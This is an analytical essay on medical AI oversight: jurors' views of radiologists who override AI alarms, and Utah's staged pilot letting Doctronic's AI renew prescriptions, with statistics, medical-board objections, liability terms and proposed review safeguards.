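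Radiologists face a more specific problem, because the AI may have marked the abnormality they missed. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the problem than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist.

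These experiments suggest that the law gives doctors a reason to follow AI, particularly when it raises an alarm. A radiologist who overrides a correct alarm may face a lawsuit with the AI's finding as evidence. Following a false alarm usually leads to another scan or a biopsy, and the patient may never learn that it was unnecessary. A careful doctor could therefore accept many false alarms for legal reasons, even when the software allows overrides and hospital policy encourages independent judgement.

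An invented example shows why the error rate could matter to a jury. Suppose an AI tool flags 100 thyroid lumps and only ten are cancer. A doctor correctly dismisses 60 of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses one cancer. If the jury hears only about that cancer, ignoring the AI looks reckless. Overriding an alarm looks much more like an ordinary medical judgement if the jury also learns that 90% of the tool's alarms are false.

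Real trials may turn out differently, because participants in these experiments read short descriptions, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other before reaching a verdict. The experiments also began with a patient who had come to harm, so they cannot show how often an override leads to a lawsuit. They are better evidence of how people judge an override afterwards than of the legal risk to a doctor.

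Even so, the results suggest some practical ways to protect the freedom to override. Developers could publish how often their software gives false alarms at hospitals like the one using it. FDA's guidance already encourages this to some extent by asking developers to describe their test results. Hospitals could record a brief clinical reason when a doctor rejects a serious warning, so that a court can see what the doctor knew at the time. This takes time, and experience with ONCOCIN suggests limiting it to disagreements that matter. Legislators could also stop developers from escaping liability merely because a doctor failed to correct the software, as California's vetoed bill would have done. That would give developers a stronger reason to fix their errors, but it would not protect a doctor who overrode advice that turned out to be right.

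## Utah's prescription pilot: removing the doctor's review in stages

American and European laws mostly require that clinicians be able to review AI advice. Utah is testing whether a state can safely remove that review. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, would use AI to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. At first a doctor checks every renewal, but the state will remove most of these checks in stages if the results are good enough.

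Normally, only licensed professionals can authorize a prescription renewal. A 2024 law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily waive state rules so companies can test AI. The state hopes faster renewals will help people with chronic conditions who would otherwise run out of medicine, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the launch as AI prescribing with "no doctor required", which was true only of the later stages.

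### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract that the state and Doctronic signed in October 2025. It lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as birth control and vitamins. Patients can get another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

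In a later memo, *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors adjust according to blood tests, and spironolactone, which can raise a patient's potassium to a dangerous level.

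To renew a blood pressure drug, for example, a patient confirms that they are in Utah, chooses a pharmacy, uploads an ID and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Under the agreement, the patient also photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and searches a national database of pharmacy records for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.

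Otherwise, the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about other medicines and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it refers the patient to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) also lists worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions as reasons for referral. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

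The pharmacist sees a label identifying the renewal as the AI's work and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. This check is useful because the pharmacist may know the patient. But Doctronic's physicians may never have met the patient, and the agreement does not require anyone to contact the doctor who first prescribed the drug.

The main weakness of the process is that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not what a doctor has decided since. A hospital may have told the patient last week to stop the drug, or a blood test may have shown kidney disease. If the patient doesn't mention it, the software may have no way to detect it. State officials considered requiring either access to the patient's medical record or a free video appointment. They recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they refuse, partly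 because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This compromise is reasonable for folic acid but harder to defend for spironolactone.

### The first 250 patients

The agreement removes the doctor's review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Renewals that a doctor reviews | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | All | Before the pharmacy receives them |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
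| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% each month | Afterwards |

Some accounts describe the phases differently. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed agreement settles this: the limit is 250 patients, with all the drugs counted together. (JD Supra also lists pain medicines among the exclusions, though ibuprofen and naproxen are on the drug list.)

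The difference matters for safety. The list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so a limit of 250 per class would require 2,250 reviews, including 250 renewals of blood thinners. Under the actual limit, doctors might review hundreds of renewals for blood pressure pills and allergy tablets but only a few for blood thinners before phase two begins.

Reaching 250 patients does not automatically end phase one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, says that Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement names several measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI and, later, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But it sets no pass mark for any of them, so officials will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

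In the later phases, a prescription may still carry the name of a doctor who has not reviewed it, so a pharmacist can't treat the name as evidence of review. The agreement protects doctors from certain licensing penalties if they are only the named prescriber and have no direct contact with the patient.

### What the reviewing doctors found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician did not agree, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The other 28% of requests went to a physician without a recommendation to renew.

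The reported percentages come without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If they held for 1,000 requests, the results would look like this:

| What the AI did | What the doctors decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither approved without more information | 22 |
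| Referred to a doctor | Doctor agreed with the referral | 193 |
| Referred to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

(The last two rows apply the reported split of 69% and 31% to every referral, though Fierce Healthcare gives it only for clinical ones.)

Most of the disagreements seem to have been about caution. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when doctors did not approve a renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. At about three months, Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

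That is reassuring, but a request for a blood test can matter a great deal if the result is bad, and the published figures do not include what the doctors found when they got the information. In phase two, the 65 renewals per 1,000 requests that the first doctor questioned would already have gone to the pharmacy by the time a doctor reviewed them. In phase three, a random sample of 5–10% would include only about three to seven of them.

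The 97% figure is generous because second reviews could only raise the approval rate. The second doctor reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, and a renewal counted as approved if either doctor approved it. A fairer test would also send the second doctor a sample of renewals that the first had approved, since the first may have missed errors in some of them.

The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic and could see the AI's recommendation. The experiments with planted errors suggest that some of them agreed with it when they would have decided differently on their own. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials say that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Even if this is right, two doctors can agree on a wrong decision because neither has the blood test result they need.

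There was little evidence about renewals before the launch. In its application, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's 81% of the time. That study tested the diagnosis of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should keep taking a drug.

### How little 250 clean reviews can rule out

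Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.2%

Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation. The table also shows how often no serious harm would be seen if the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000.

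| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Seriously harming 1.2% of patients, or 1,200 in every 100,000, would be terrible for a service of this kind. Nobody has suggested that Doctronic's rate is that high, but a perfect phase one could not rule it out. Even if both phases were perfect, a rate of about one in 400 would still be possible.

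The first row shows the problem with counting all drugs together. If ten of the first 250 patients take blood thinners and all ten do well, the rate of serious harm among such patients could still be as high as 26%.

These calculations also assume that doctors recognize every dangerous renewal. If they catch only 60%, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be about 2% after 250 reviews that find none. Some harms appear only after the review, such as a stomach bleed six weeks later. Doctronic must report harms it learns of, but a patient who is hospitalized may not think to tell the company.

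### Who gets a veto?

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because otherwise people may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report (Perrone, 2026), dates the letter to March, but that was when officials discussed the pilot with the board.

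The state refused the next day. It replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It added that the board's role is advisory and that the members should have acted through a public meeting. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told Perrone that its members had essentially heard "no, you don't have a say in it".

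The state's main argument for the pilot, that doctors review everything, works only for phase one. The purpose of the pilot is to find out whether doctors can stop reviewing, and the board was worried mostly about what happens once they do.

The board also overstated its case, because ordinary renewals often involve little reassessment. According to the state's memo, covering clinicians commonly approve renewals from a queue with limited review of recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency supply without the prescriber's permission. The state acknowledges in the memo that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review each request, and that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

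Two weeks after the letter, the state proposed changes in response to concerns from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer the patient to a physician if any answer was yes. These patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and another review every six months. People who take prednisone long-term or the diuretic chlorthalidone would need similar visits.

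These changes are good but leave gaps. The proposal covers the three clot-preventing drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, but not ticagrelor, which is on the original list and also raises the risk of bleeding. The state did not propose blood tests for spironolactone either.

The changes suggest that the state should have consulted the board earlier, but not necessarily that the board should have a veto. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI prescribing, told Perrone that opposition comes mainly from clinicians' economic fears. That is too dismissive, since the board's concerns led to specific safety proposals. Still, doctors have a financial interest, and a veto could deny a useful service to people who have no doctor. It might work better to give independent clinicians a narrower power to approve or reject each move to a less supervised phase, using criteria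 the state has already published.

The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians, a national association of internists, wants the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety. In its letter, the college also asks for continued physician oversight and a system for reporting harm.

Liability for mistakes was also disputed. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and its memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Without such a change, Doctronic might not have accepted responsibility for a phase-three decision that harmed a patient, even though no doctor had made that decision.

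### The FDA stays out of it

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But the FDA could treat it as a medical device, because the federal exemption for decision support probably does not cover software that releases prescriptions by itself.

An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not tell him whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The pilot can continue because the FDA has not intervened, but that does not settle whether it is legal.

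### From renewals to first prescriptions

In the latest account of the pilot's progress, Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy about seven months in. The company had told Perrone in July that it expected to move to automated renewals soon. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, and the pilot could continue after that only under the single extension of up to a year that the contract allows.

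The state has commissioned an independent evaluation, which will include checking the data Doctronic reports. This partly answers a criticism made in March in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), that no such evaluation was planned. Until the evaluators publish their results, the evidence consists mostly of judgements by the company's own doctors.

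Utah has approved a bolder pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app can prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults who have not had them before. The app uses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

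Nolla's AI has the harder clinical task, because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Yet its period of advance review is shorter than Doctronic's, and 100 clean cases would not rule out a harm rate of about 3%. The shorter period may still be reasonable, since the pilot excludes pills and severe acne, and a bad reaction to a cream is usually much less serious than a bleed. Nolla's daily reviews also improve on Doctronic's agreement, which sets no deadline for phase-two reviews.

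A second company, August AI, has approval to refill prescriptions in Utah but had not started by October. Officials have asked the medical board to help them assess about 40 more proposals. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

### When to stop reviewing, and when to start again

Ordinary renewals sometimes cause harm, and so does running out of medicine, so it is unreasonable to demand that AI never make a serious mistake. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning patients to AI or ordinary renewals and following both groups through hospital and pharmacy records. But detecting a doubling of serious harm, from one patient in 1,000 to two, would take about 23,500 patients in each group (at the usual 80% power). That is far more than phases one and two would provide, though several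 states could pool their results.

A state that can't wait for such a trial could at least set different requirements for different drugs. A few hundred reviews may be enough for vitamin D, but blood thinners need thousands, or continued review. In phase three, doctors could also review riskier drugs more often. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, 50 of them for blood thinners, a random 10% sample will include about five of those 50. With the same 100 reviews, doctors could check all 50 and still sample 50 of the others.

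Officials should find out how well the reviewing doctors catch mistakes before relying on agreement rates. During phase one, Doctronic could add invented cases with known errors to the doctors' queue. This would put nobody at risk because no real prescription would follow. Some doctors could also decide on real requests before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Any major change to the software should bring back advance review, at least for the cases it affects. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. This may help patients, but the phase one reviews would then apply to an older, more cautious version of the software. The same applies when the company adds drugs. Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, hopes to include GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system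 has proved safe.

A rise in disagreement should also trigger a return to full review. If doctors normally question 9% of the AI's renewals, they would question about 18 in a monthly sample of 200. Chance alone would push the number to 27 or more only about one month in 40, so a result that high would justify restoring advance review while someone investigates. A serious injury should immediately restore advance review for the drug involved. Utah's agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but contains no automatic triggers like these.
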